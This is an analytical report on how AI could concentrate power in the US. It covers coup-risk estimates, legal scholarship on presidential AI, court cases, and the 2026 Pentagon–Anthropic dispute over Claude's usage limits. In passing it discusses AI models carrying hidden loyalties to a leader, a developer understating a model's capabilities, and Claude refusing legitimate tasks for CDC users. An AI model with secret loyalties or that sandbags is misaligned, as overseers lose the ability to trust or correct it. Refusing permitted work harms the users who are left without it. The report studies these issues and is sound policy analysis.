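These are reasons resistance could fail, but they don't show that it would. Americans who had lost their jobs could still vote, and Hadshar doesn't expect anyone to take that right away. Her account is also harder to test than a prediction of a coup, because there is no single event to look for. She said she would not be very worried about extreme concentration of power if AI never advanced beyond its level at the time of the interview.

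Nationalisation could prevent a scenario in which company owners hold the power, by putting elected officials in charge of the models. But it would also give the government revenue directly from AI, making it less dependent on taxpayers.

### Reasons for doubt

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to change how they work before they gain much from a new technology. Factory owners got little benefit from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them. Organisations are slower still where mistakes can kill people. If this applies to armies, legislators and judges will have years to set rules before machines replace many soldiers.

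Slow adoption would protect a country best against AI that is openly or secretly loyal to a leader, because such AI is most dangerous once institutions depend on it. It would help less against a leader with exclusive access to advanced AI. If courts and legislatures took ten years to adopt good AI while a few people around the president took one year, slow adoption would make the imbalance worse. Governments also move faster in emergencies, and a leader who found an agency obstructive would have a reason to automate it first.

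Some military writers doubt that AI can replace commanders. *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023) argues that war requires inferring the best explanation from incomplete evidence, that machine learning only generalises from past data, and that more computing power cannot close this gap. The argument concerned the narrow systems of the time, and it is less convincing now that models can prove famous theorems. Even if it is right, a leader could keep human generals and replace only the soldiers who might refuse their orders.

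A better reason for doubt is that robots need factories, spare parts and electricity, and data centres need chips. According to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, Nvidia accounted for 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and three American companies control over two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A leader who lost the cooperation of these companies could not easily expand or replace an AI workforce. This concentration could also encourage a plotter, though, since a few companies are easier to coerce or win over than thousands. And a president who had already seized power could keep using the chips already in American data centres.

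Rival centres of power would also resist. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. AI developers are also rivals, and in June Cotra (2026) observed in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another in capability. But she thinks an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research, could make the situation extremely precarious.

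### Estimates, and what would change them

Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent over the next 30 years, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, though he calls the number "very made up". He thinks it fairly likely that a few companies will build superintelligence and that their leaders will use it to gain some extra power. He is less sure that anyone would go as far as planting a secret loyalty in an AI, or that it would work. He suggests giving each of two uncertain steps a 40 per cent chance, which makes 16 per cent for both, and treats 10 per cent as roughly in that range. He also wonders whether the figure should be higher, since a coup could come from either a company or the executive branch.

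Stefan Torges, a researcher at Forethought, published newer estimates in November 2026 in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, posted on the LessWrong forum under the name nonplus (2026). He gave a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people would end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what its controllers intend. The figure is not directly comparable with Davidson's, because it covers the whole world and includes the possibility that an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. Torges based it partly on intuition and partly on a simple model whose inputs are also intuitive estimates.

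His breakdown is more useful than his total. Most of the risk involves a head of government, and one of the two largest routes is an alliance between a democratic leader and a leading AI company. Routes that involve a company leader acting alone add up to only about 8 per cent, mainly because a company would have to get past its own government. On these figures, even if nationalisation removed all of these routes, about two thirds of the risk would remain. Nationalisation could also increase the remaining risk, since a president would no longer need to persuade a company to join him.

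The exact numbers deserve little weight. We could learn more about each step of the argument from events over the next few years.

| Question | Would support the worry | Would support the doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Do armies replace people? | Units that could operate at home need no human to carry out or approve orders | People remain in those units and can stop the machines |
| Do agencies replace people? | Governments automate prosecution, policing or the running of elections and dismiss the staff | Officials use AI but keep the authority and time to refuse |
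| Can inspectors find hidden loyalties? | They miss loyalties that researchers plant as a test | They find them reliably, even in models stronger than their own |
| Who has the best models? | One developer pulls far ahead, or only the executive gets its strongest systems | Rivals stay close, and courts, legislators and reporters get similar systems |
| How much can robots do? | They can fight, and build and repair other robots, with little human help | They still depend on large human crews and suppliers |

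Outsiders may struggle to observe some of this. Armed forces keep many of their systems secret, and a developer planning to misuse its best model would have a strong reason to understate what the model could do.

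## Can legislatures and courts oversee a government that runs on AI?

Legislatures and courts can oversee automated decisions if they find out about them in time and know which officials are responsible. AI could make both harder. American law gives presidents broad powers that no president has had the staff, time or information to use fully. If AI removes these practical limits, courts may find that much of what a president then does is legal.

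### Emergencies, enforcement and propaganda

*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) describes five ways AI could concentrate power in the White House. Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department, says none of them requires AGI.

Courts have usually deferred to presidents who use emergency powers, from Abraham Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports to the internment of Japanese Americans. The main practical limit on these powers was that emergencies were rare and ended. Rozenshtein thinks AI could make emergencies continuous, because hostile states could use it to attack power grids, banks and water systems at any time. In his example, a president responds to such an attack by ordering AI to monitor all network traffic and screen financial transactions. The crisis passes within 48 hours, but the monitoring continues.

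Rozenshtein cited President Trump's tariffs as a current example of emergency power. The Supreme Court later struck them down, so judges may defer less readily than he suggested, though the Court was slow to rule.

AI could also change how the government enforces ordinary laws. The United States has thousands of criminal statutes and far more regulations, and officials have never had enough staff to enforce them all. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges normally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, partly because agencies have to ration their resources. Congress set harsh penalties expecting that officials, short of staff, would reserve them for serious cases. If AI detected every violation, the same laws would become much more severe without a vote in Congress.

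A president could defend total enforcement by pointing to the Constitution, which tells presidents to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". Rozenshtein thinks courts might approve, since software can treat identical cases identically. But a president could also use the software only against political opponents. The Constitution forbids this, but defendants rarely manage to prove a political motive.

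The third change is in how much the government can say to the public. The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict other people's speech, but not what the government itself says. Until now, cost and staff have limited how much it could say. AI could write a different message for every voter at almost no cost. Rozenshtein cites leaked documents about GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose system monitors millions of posts a day and writes personalised replies. He imagines an American president using a similar system to discredit a congressional investigation.

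Rozenshtein's imaginary president also persuades social media companies to hide news of the hearings, which would probably be illegal already. The Supreme Court held unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech. Drowning out the news with the government's own messages would be much harder to challenge.

### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, uses the term "double black box" for AI in national security. The outer box is official secrecy, which keeps most people from learning what the government did. The inner box is the AI, because even its programmers generally cannot see why it made a particular recommendation. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks argues that AI will make existing oversight problems worse. If legislators learn of a mistaken military strike, for example,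 they will also have to work out whether the commander or the software was to blame.

Courts already avoid many disputes about war and intelligence. Under the political question doctrine, they leave some decisions entirely to the elected branches, and the state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence. Congress has had more chance to intervene, because military operations used to take long enough for somebody to object. Rozenshtein describes a hypothetical cyberattack that leaves no time for this. Foreign software probes the American electricity grid at 3:47 a.m., and within three minutes an American AI has counterattacked and disabled the other country's air defences. The president hears about it at breakfast, and congressional leaders learn of it later from the news.

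In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (2025), Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, reviews Deeks's book on the subject. Patel points out that oversight can run into difficulty even earlier, because legislators may not know that officials used AI to produce an intelligence report and so may not realise there is anything to investigate.

Secrecy is probably the more serious obstacle. Congress cannot see inside a general's mind either, but it can question the general under oath and ask for the orders. In the cyberattack example, someone wrote the rules that allowed the machine to counterattack. Congress could demand to see such rules before anyone used them, which would be more useful than a briefing afterwards.

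Deeks proposes a law on high-risk national security AI modelled on the one for covert action, which requires presidents to report secret operations to Congress. Patel points out that such laws are designed for separate events, whereas an AI that advises commanders may run continuously, so Congress would have to decide which of its many outputs to hear about. Patel is more hopeful about publishing edited documents. Congress has required the government to review important opinions of the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for release, and the released opinions have helped outsiders judge surveillance programmes that officials had hidden for years.

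### The president's preferences in every office

Rozenshtein's last mechanism concerns the president's control over federal employees. According to unitary executive theory, the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore control everyone who uses it. The Supreme Court has increasingly accepted this theory, but no president can personally supervise nearly three million people. President Truman predicted that his successor, General Eisenhower, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and nothing would happen.

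Officials might have to check their decisions with an AI trained on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, even on subjects the president had never considered, such as permits to build on wetlands or the labelling of organic food. White House staff would regularly show the president a sample of the AI's answers and correct it where he disagreed.

The government has tried something much simpler. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team, asked federal employees to list what they had done that week. Rozenshtein reported that DOGE used a Meta AI model to assess the replies, though he later said he did not know how far this had gone.

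The law professor Jack Goldsmith was sceptical when he interviewed Rozenshtein in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. He asked how an AI could have known what Trump wanted when American forces struck a suspected drug-smuggling boat off Venezuela a second time. Trump said afterwards that he would not have wanted the second strike. Rozenshtein replied that an AI would add least in such prominent cases, where senior people already try to guess the president's wishes. It would matter more in obscure offices, and it would only have to follow those wishes better than the present staff do.

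Goldsmith also doubted that the government was competent enough to build such a system within three to five years. Rozenshtein partly agreed, but thought some decisions would be easy to automate. For instance, a model could score every asylum application, and one president could set it to reject nearly all of them and the next to accept nearly all. He added that even a 10 per cent increase in presidential power would be a very big change. This modest version of his argument is much easier to believe than one in which a single AI makes every government decision.

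### Leaks, speed and anonymity

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) describes several other problems that would make abuses harder to discover and stop. AI might not refuse unlawful orders as officials sometimes do, and it would not leak information by default. Congress and the public learned of the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq because people spoke up. Government AI will be built to keep secrets, so officials may prefer to use it for their most controversial work.

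AI could also finish a task before a judge could stop it. Courts prevent harm mainly through injunctions, which order someone to do something or stop doing it. If an agency uses AI to act against thousands of people overnight, those people can only seek a remedy afterwards, and compensation is especially hard to get from the federal government.

It would also not always be clear who had acted. If an AI agent hacked a rival politician's email, the victim might be unable to show that the government was operating the agent, and a court cannot order an unknown defendant to stop.

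O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that AI had not yet transformed the executive branch when they wrote in May 2026. They expect the government to keep adopting software more slowly than private companies do.

### Visa overstays, from order to court review

Rozenshtein illustrates complete enforcement with an order to find every foreigner who has overstayed in the United States. In this example, the Department of Homeland Security builds software that compares arrivals with departures and starts a case against everyone who appears to have overstayed. Immigration officers follow the software's instructions without using their own judgement.

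US Customs and Border Protection's *Entry/Exit Overstay Report* (2026) lists 482,954 suspected overstays still in the country at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. By 6 February 2025 the number had fallen to 427,204, because the others had left or become permanent residents. If software had acted on the first count immediately, more than one case in nine would have concerned somebody whose situation was about to resolve itself.

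Some people on such a list have not overstayed. NFAP's *Analysis of DHS Overstay Report* (2025) notes that the suspected overstay rate for students and exchange visitors fell from 3.5 to 2.03 per cent over 15 months as the government updated its records.

The people affected would normally get a hearing before an immigration judge, who works for the Justice Department, which is part of the executive branch. An independent federal court could usually review the deportation order only afterwards. A 1996 law also bars lower courts from suspending the main deportation provisions for whole groups, so most people would have to fight their cases one by one.

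Something similar happened to foreign students in 2025, though officials seem to have used ordinary database matching rather than AI. *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide by the American Institute of Physics, explains that Homeland Security compared 1.3 million student records with a police database that includes crime victims, missing persons and people who were never charged. The search produced about 16,000 matches, and officials kept about 6,400 after discarding false ones. The State Department then revoked about 3,000 visas.

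One of the students was Mansi Reddy Bushireddy, an Indian computer science graduate in Texas. Her lawsuit in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Bushireddy v. Lyons*, shows when each check took effect.

| Date | Event | Effect of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-March 2025 | Homeland Security starts matching records | None, because the students do not know |
| 4 April | Officials end Bushireddy's student status over a shoplifting charge that prosecutors had dropped | She can sue, but risks arrest and deportation |
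| 21 April | A judge orders the government to restore her status | The order protects her after 17 days |
| May | A judge in another case blocks such terminations nationwide | Students who never sued also gain protection |
| 18 March 2026 | Bushireddy's judge rules the termination unlawful | The ruling does not restore her visa |

A human reviewer could have prevented the mistake, because the government's spreadsheet recorded in capital letters that the charge had been dismissed. A senior official testified that staff had reviewed the matches case by case, but AIP could not establish whether this review had spared anyone. Human review therefore does little good if the reviewer does not read the file or is afraid to object.

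The courts eventually forced the government to retreat, and it restored the status of all the students. But no court could review the State Department's decisions to revoke their visas. Students without visas could stay and study, but if they went home to see their families, they might not be able to return. The department revoked 8,000 student visas in 2025, according to AIP's *Developments following reactivations*.

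An automated campaign against overstays could reach more than 60 times as many people as the student campaign did, perhaps in a single day, and it would be harder to stop. JURIST's *US federal judge blocks Trump administration from terminating international student visas* (2025) reports that the judge who issued the nationwide order in May reasoned that the student campaign affected students across the country in the same way. A month later, in another case, the Supreme Court sharply limited orders that protect people who have not sued, though group lawsuits remain possible.

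### Why the president gains more than Congress

Alexander Hamilton argued in 1788 that the country needed a single president because one person could act with "activity, secrecy, and dispatch". The same qualities make it easier for a president to use AI. A president can order hundreds of agencies to adopt a system, whereas Congress needs majorities in two chambers to act. O'Keefe and colleagues add that members of Congress tend to defend their party more than their institution. If so, the personal ambition that Madison relied on to protect each branch may not protect Congress.

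The executive also has more data and more tasks to use AI on. It holds tax, immigration and police records, and companies such as Palantir already combine databases from dozens of agencies. The executive can classify much of what it knows, while Congress often has to ask it for the information needed for oversight. The executive carries out most of the government's work, so it has far more tasks to automate.

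O'Keefe and colleagues think AI tends to centralise power more generally, because one institution can control data centres and model weights more easily than it can control the skills of millions of people.

AI might instead strengthen congressional oversight. Congress has few technical experts, so a committee with ten staff might gain more from cheap expert labour than an agency with 10,000. AI could read a million pages of agency records for the committee in an afternoon. But the committee would first have to get the records, and a president who refused to hand them over could still delay the committee for years.

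### *Trump v. Slaughter* and an independent AI regulator

For much of the last century, Congress tried to protect some regulators from presidential pressure by limiting the president's power to dismiss them. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement in 1935 for the Federal Trade Commission, which deals with unfair business practices. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, because her service did not fit his priorities. Members of at least eight agencies sued over similar dismissals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*.

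The Supreme Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (29 June 2026), overruling what remained of the 1935 decision. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, penalises companies and sues them. He held that anyone who uses that power must answer to the president, who must therefore be free to dismiss them. Roberts thought this made the government more accountable, because voters would know whom to blame.

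A regulator that licensed AI models or fined developers would almost certainly be using executive power too, so a president could dismiss its leaders for blocking an ally's model or approving a critic's. Wilf-Townsend (2026) concludes in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* that the decision rules out one of the most popular proposals for governing AI. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had proposed an independent body to license advanced models.

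The Court left some room for independence. It did not decide the status of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, and it said that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work. Congress could probably set up its own body to test models and publish the results, as long as officials under the president decided how to respond.

The ruling also matters for nationalisation. When Congress put nuclear technology under the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, it let the president remove the commissioners only for specified failings. Congress probably could not protect the head of a national AGI project in the same way today, especially if the project worked for the armed forces. Supporters of nationalisation who want an independent public body would need a different design or have to accept that the president could dismiss its director at any time.

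Some people think the ruling makes little practical difference. MacCarthy (2026) argues this in *The Supreme Court’s Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided*. Freedman says in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* that regulators already had good reasons to please the president. He runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent testing of AI, and suggests that CAISI and accredited private testers should measure how dangerous models are, while elected officials decide how much danger to accept.

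A reader asked why a president would respect a measurement he disliked, given that the government had overridden Anthropic's assessment of its models in June. Wilf-Townsend answers, more modestly than Freedman, that private auditors could not stop the president but could give the public a second expert opinion when officials and a company disagreed about secret evidence. The auditors would also need protection from the companies. Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat found that auditors chosen and paid by factories underreported pollution. When the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a common fund, the reports became more accurate and pollution fell.

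States can pass their own AI laws even without an independent regulator. But within days of the ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the FTC said that federal trade law could override some of them, although the statute has no express provision for this (Branch (2026), in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*). A president who controls federal agencies may therefore be able to weaken checks outside the federal government too.

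### Does bureaucratic friction protect voters or thwart them?

Goldsmith's main objection to Rozenshtein is that voters elect the president but not the bureaucracy. If officials delay a policy that people voted for, he argues, an AI that carries it out faster makes the government more democratic. He does not see why anyone should call the result a dictatorship, provided the AI obeys the law.

Rozenshtein replies that the president is only one expression of what voters want, since they also elect Congress. He thinks a balance between the president, Congress and career officials represents voters better than the president can alone. He suggests imagining a president one dislikes holding the same power. Policies could also swing sharply after each election if every office immediately adopted the new president's views.

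Goldsmith has the better argument when the president's policy is lawful, and Rozenshtein when it is not. The same independence lets an official obstruct a lawful policy and refuse an illegal one, so removing all friction would eliminate both the obstruction and the refusal. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether designers could remove useless friction while keeping the friction that protects liberty, for example with law-following AI. Nobody has yet shown how to do this reliably, so Goldsmith's condition that the AI obeys the law is demanding.

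### Records, and AI for the other branches

An automated government could in some ways be easier to inspect than a human one. Officials forget conversations and sometimes avoid writing things down, but software can record every instruction and answer. The judge in Bushireddy's case could see from the spreadsheet in evidence that the government had ignored the dismissal of her charge. With a full record of an AI system, a court could also test how the system would have treated a thousand similar people.

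Oversight works only if officials keep the records and let somebody outside the executive see them. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways to build such access into government AI. The AI could send regular updates to congressional committees, report serious abuses to them, or comply automatically with court orders. A separate AI could inspect secret systems and tell legislators only whether those systems had broken the rules. O'Keefe and colleagues present these ideas as research questions and do not claim that anyone has solved them.

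Congress and the courts could also use AI. It could help legislators negotiate and draft a law quickly after an abuse, and help judges understand technical evidence without relying on the government's experts. But AI would not make legislators willing to confront a president of their own party, and the president could veto any bill they passed. Courts are more likely to benefit, because a single judge can act without a majority, though only after somebody brings a case.

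### The president's own model

In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, Jason DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, thinks Rozenshtein has overlooked the most important use of AI. DiNapoli expects the greatest change to come from an AI that gathers information from the whole government and advises the president directly. It might have a separate agent for each department, to keep one agent's mistakes from spreading and let auditors see what each agent had done. DiNapoli considers such a model inevitable because company executives and the president's own subordinates already use AI to make decisions.

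Most current restrictions on government AI would not bind the model, because they come from executive orders and agency rules that a president need not follow. DiNapoli does find some limits. The Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, would still apply to the data the model collected on Americans. The Presidential Records Act would probably cover some of the model's questions and answers. Congress could also refuse to fund the model unless it kept complete logs.

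These limits would do more to preserve evidence than to prevent a bad decision. While in office, a president could also keep the logs from Congress by claiming executive privilege, which protects confidential advice.

DiNapoli also asks whether a president may simply do what the model recommends. Justice Department lawyers have long held that presidents cannot delegate certain decisions, such as whether to sign a bill. A president who always followed an AI's advice might be delegating those decisions in practice. But a court could consider this only if someone with a right to sue could show that the model had made the decision, and most of the evidence would be in the White House.

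## What did the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic show about courts and companies as checks?

In February 2026 the US government tried to cut Anthropic off from all federal agencies and military contractors after the company refused to drop two limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude. A court in California stopped most of this within a month, but an appeals court in Washington later let the Pentagon keep its own ban. The company and the courts partly limited how the government could punish a developer, but they had much less effect on what the government could do with AI, because other developers were willing to supply it.

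### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret work, and in July 2025 gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users already prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. At the time, the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk.

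That autumn the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent them. Better models might remove the first objection, but removing the second would require new laws.

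The two sides' private emails stayed polite, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Both sides were sharper in public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, while Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

They met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security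 and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

### The ban

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though the Pentagon and some others had six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails.

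Agencies obeyed quickly. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury removed it within about a week. The Pentagon completed its paperwork afterwards. On 2 March Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memo that called the company an unacceptable threat to national security. Hegseth signed the formal designations the next day. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received them, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

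Hegseth had used both section 3252 of the code that governs the armed forces, which dates from a defence bill Congress passed in 2010, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) of 2018. Challenges under FASCSA go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March, one there and one in California.

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the president's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under section 3252. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.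 Civilian agencies could then use Claude, but the Pentagon could keep it out of its own systems and its contractors' military work.

### Why two courts reached different results

In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and the Fifth by giving the company no chance to respond first. Much of the evidence came from officials' own words. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Before that week, the Pentagon had recorded no supply chain concerns about the company.

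The government also changed its account of the danger. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might hide sabotage in a future version. Lin found no reason to expect this, and noted that the Pentagon tests each version before using it. She also held that section 3252 concerns covert sabotage by "an adversary" and does not cover a supplier that openly insists on contract terms.

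On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. FASCSA is broader than section 3252. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. Katsas held that a company manipulates a model when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive.

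On this reasoning, the restrictions built into Claude were the risk. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". He cited tasks that Claude had refused to do for government users and a dispute about its use in an overseas military operation.

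There is little evidence that Anthropic had ever interfered. The refusals that government lawyers stressed in California happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a software supplier about Claude's use in the overseas operation, but Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

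But Katsas's worry does not depend on bad faith. A model trained to avoid one kind of task may also refuse a similar task that its developer would have allowed, and tests cannot cover every situation in a war. A military has good reason to avoid such a model, but it is less clear why the government needs to declare the supplier a security risk. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could simply decline to buy a product that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

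At the hearing, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the government's actions against Anthropic "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*). In her dissent, she argued that Congress passed FASCSA to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She warned that the ruling made contractors choose between accepting the secretary's demands and "being designated a national security threat".

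Her warning could apply to any leading developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. FASCSA does require the secretary to find that an exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure would work. But the majority treated the Pentagon's procedural failings as harmless because a fuller process would not have changed Hegseth's mind. These requirements offer little protection if officials can skip them because they have already made up their minds.

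| Issue | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
| Who can pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Does openly restricting a model count? | No | Yes, if the restrictions could stop it working as the military needs |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
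| Was the process fair? | No, Anthropic needed a chance to respond first | Yes, it got prompt notice and could contest the decision |
| Result | Designation struck down, along with the wider bans | Designation upheld |

The wording of the two laws explains why one designation fell and the other survived, but not why the courts disagreed about free speech. They may have disagreed partly because they were judging different measures. The Pentagon had an obvious practical reason to stop using a product whose terms it rejected. Such a reason is much harder to find for making the housing finance regulator stop using Claude, or for forbidding contractors to use it in work unrelated to the military. The threat to use the Defense Production Act and Michael's friendly email also make it difficult to believe that officials saw Anthropic as a saboteur. Lin's ruling is therefore most convincing on the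 wider bans. The legal case for excluding Claude from the Pentagon's own systems is stronger, though Henderson's objection to how the Pentagon did it is serious.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It also objected that the Pentagon had skipped procedures, and raised claims about due process and retaliation.

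A week later, 17 former national security officials filed a brief in support, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and Jake Sullivan, a former national security adviser. According to MeriTalk, they argued that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before the formal determination and found the reasons later, which they called "the hallmark of pretext". They warned that any future administration could use the ruling to punish a company that fell out of favour. They also thought that developers would be reluctant to add safeguards if the Pentagon could declare a developer a risk because it disliked one of them. The government, they added, could lose access to Anthropic's most capable models because of the ban.

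On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). That is hard to accept, since the majority's reading of "manipulate" could affect every company that sells AI to the government. Two days later Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction. By early December the court had not announced a decision, so the Pentagon's ban remained in force.

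### Restraint or veto?

Supporters of Anthropic can say that the system worked. A company refused a demand it thought dangerous and publicly explained why. The government retaliated with measures that exceeded its legal powers, and an independent judge stopped them. The clearest example is Hegseth's order to contractors. Government lawyers conceded that no statute authorised it, but he never withdrew it. If Judge Lin had not intervened, contractors would have had to guess whether he meant it.

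Hegseth saw the dispute as an attempt by "unelected tech executives" to seize a veto over military operations. This applies the legitimacy argument for government control to a contract. Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, calls this "reverse regulation", meaning that a private company regulates its government. Gantt thinks contractual limits set by a company are undemocratic and brittle, and may take the place of stronger legal protections.

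One claim in Michael's court declaration supports Hegseth's complaint. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time for permission to go beyond one of the two limits. Few military commanders would want to have to reach a supplier before acting. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond those limits, but a company that grants exceptions one at a time is much closer to taking part in military decisions than one that sets a fixed rule.

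Still, most of what Anthropic did was not a veto, because a supplier that declines to sell something does not stop the customer from buying it elsewhere, and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon do so. A refusal would be closer to a veto if one company had a model that nobody else could match. The better a developer's model, the more its refusal limits what the government can do. A company with AGI would therefore have more power to restrain a bad government or obstruct a good one.

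The promise to use AI only lawfully is also weaker than it sounds, because the executive normally decides first what the law allows, and secrecy can delay any challenge. If Amodei was right that surveillance law has not caught up with AI, the Pentagon was asking Anthropic to rely on rules that Congress had never considered for AI surveillance.

Rozenshtein has argued that Congress should set the rules for military AI, instead of leaving them to the Pentagon and a company. He also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic in March, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Someone can think a company is the wrong body to set limits and still object when officials punish it for trying.

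His view has the best answer to both complaints. A law against mass surveillance with AI would bind every supplier and every future defence secretary, and voters could replace the people who wrote it. A contract binds only its parties, who can change it whenever they agree. But Congress showed little interest. Section 3252 required Hegseth to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work. He sent six identical letters that did not discuss any, and Congress did not ask for more information.

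### What each check stopped, and how fast

| Check | What it stopped | Time taken | What happened meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's refusal | Permission to use Claude for the two purposes | None | The government punished the company and turned to its rivals |
| California court | The government-wide ban, the order to contractors and one designation | 27 days from the ban to a temporary order, six months to a final one | Agencies removed Claude, and customers began to reconsider using it |
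| D.C. Circuit | Nothing so far | 200 days from lawsuit to ruling | The Pentagon's ban stayed in force |
| The Pentagon's own procedures | Nothing | None | Hegseth announced the result before the review |
| Congress | Nothing | None | Committees received incomplete notices |

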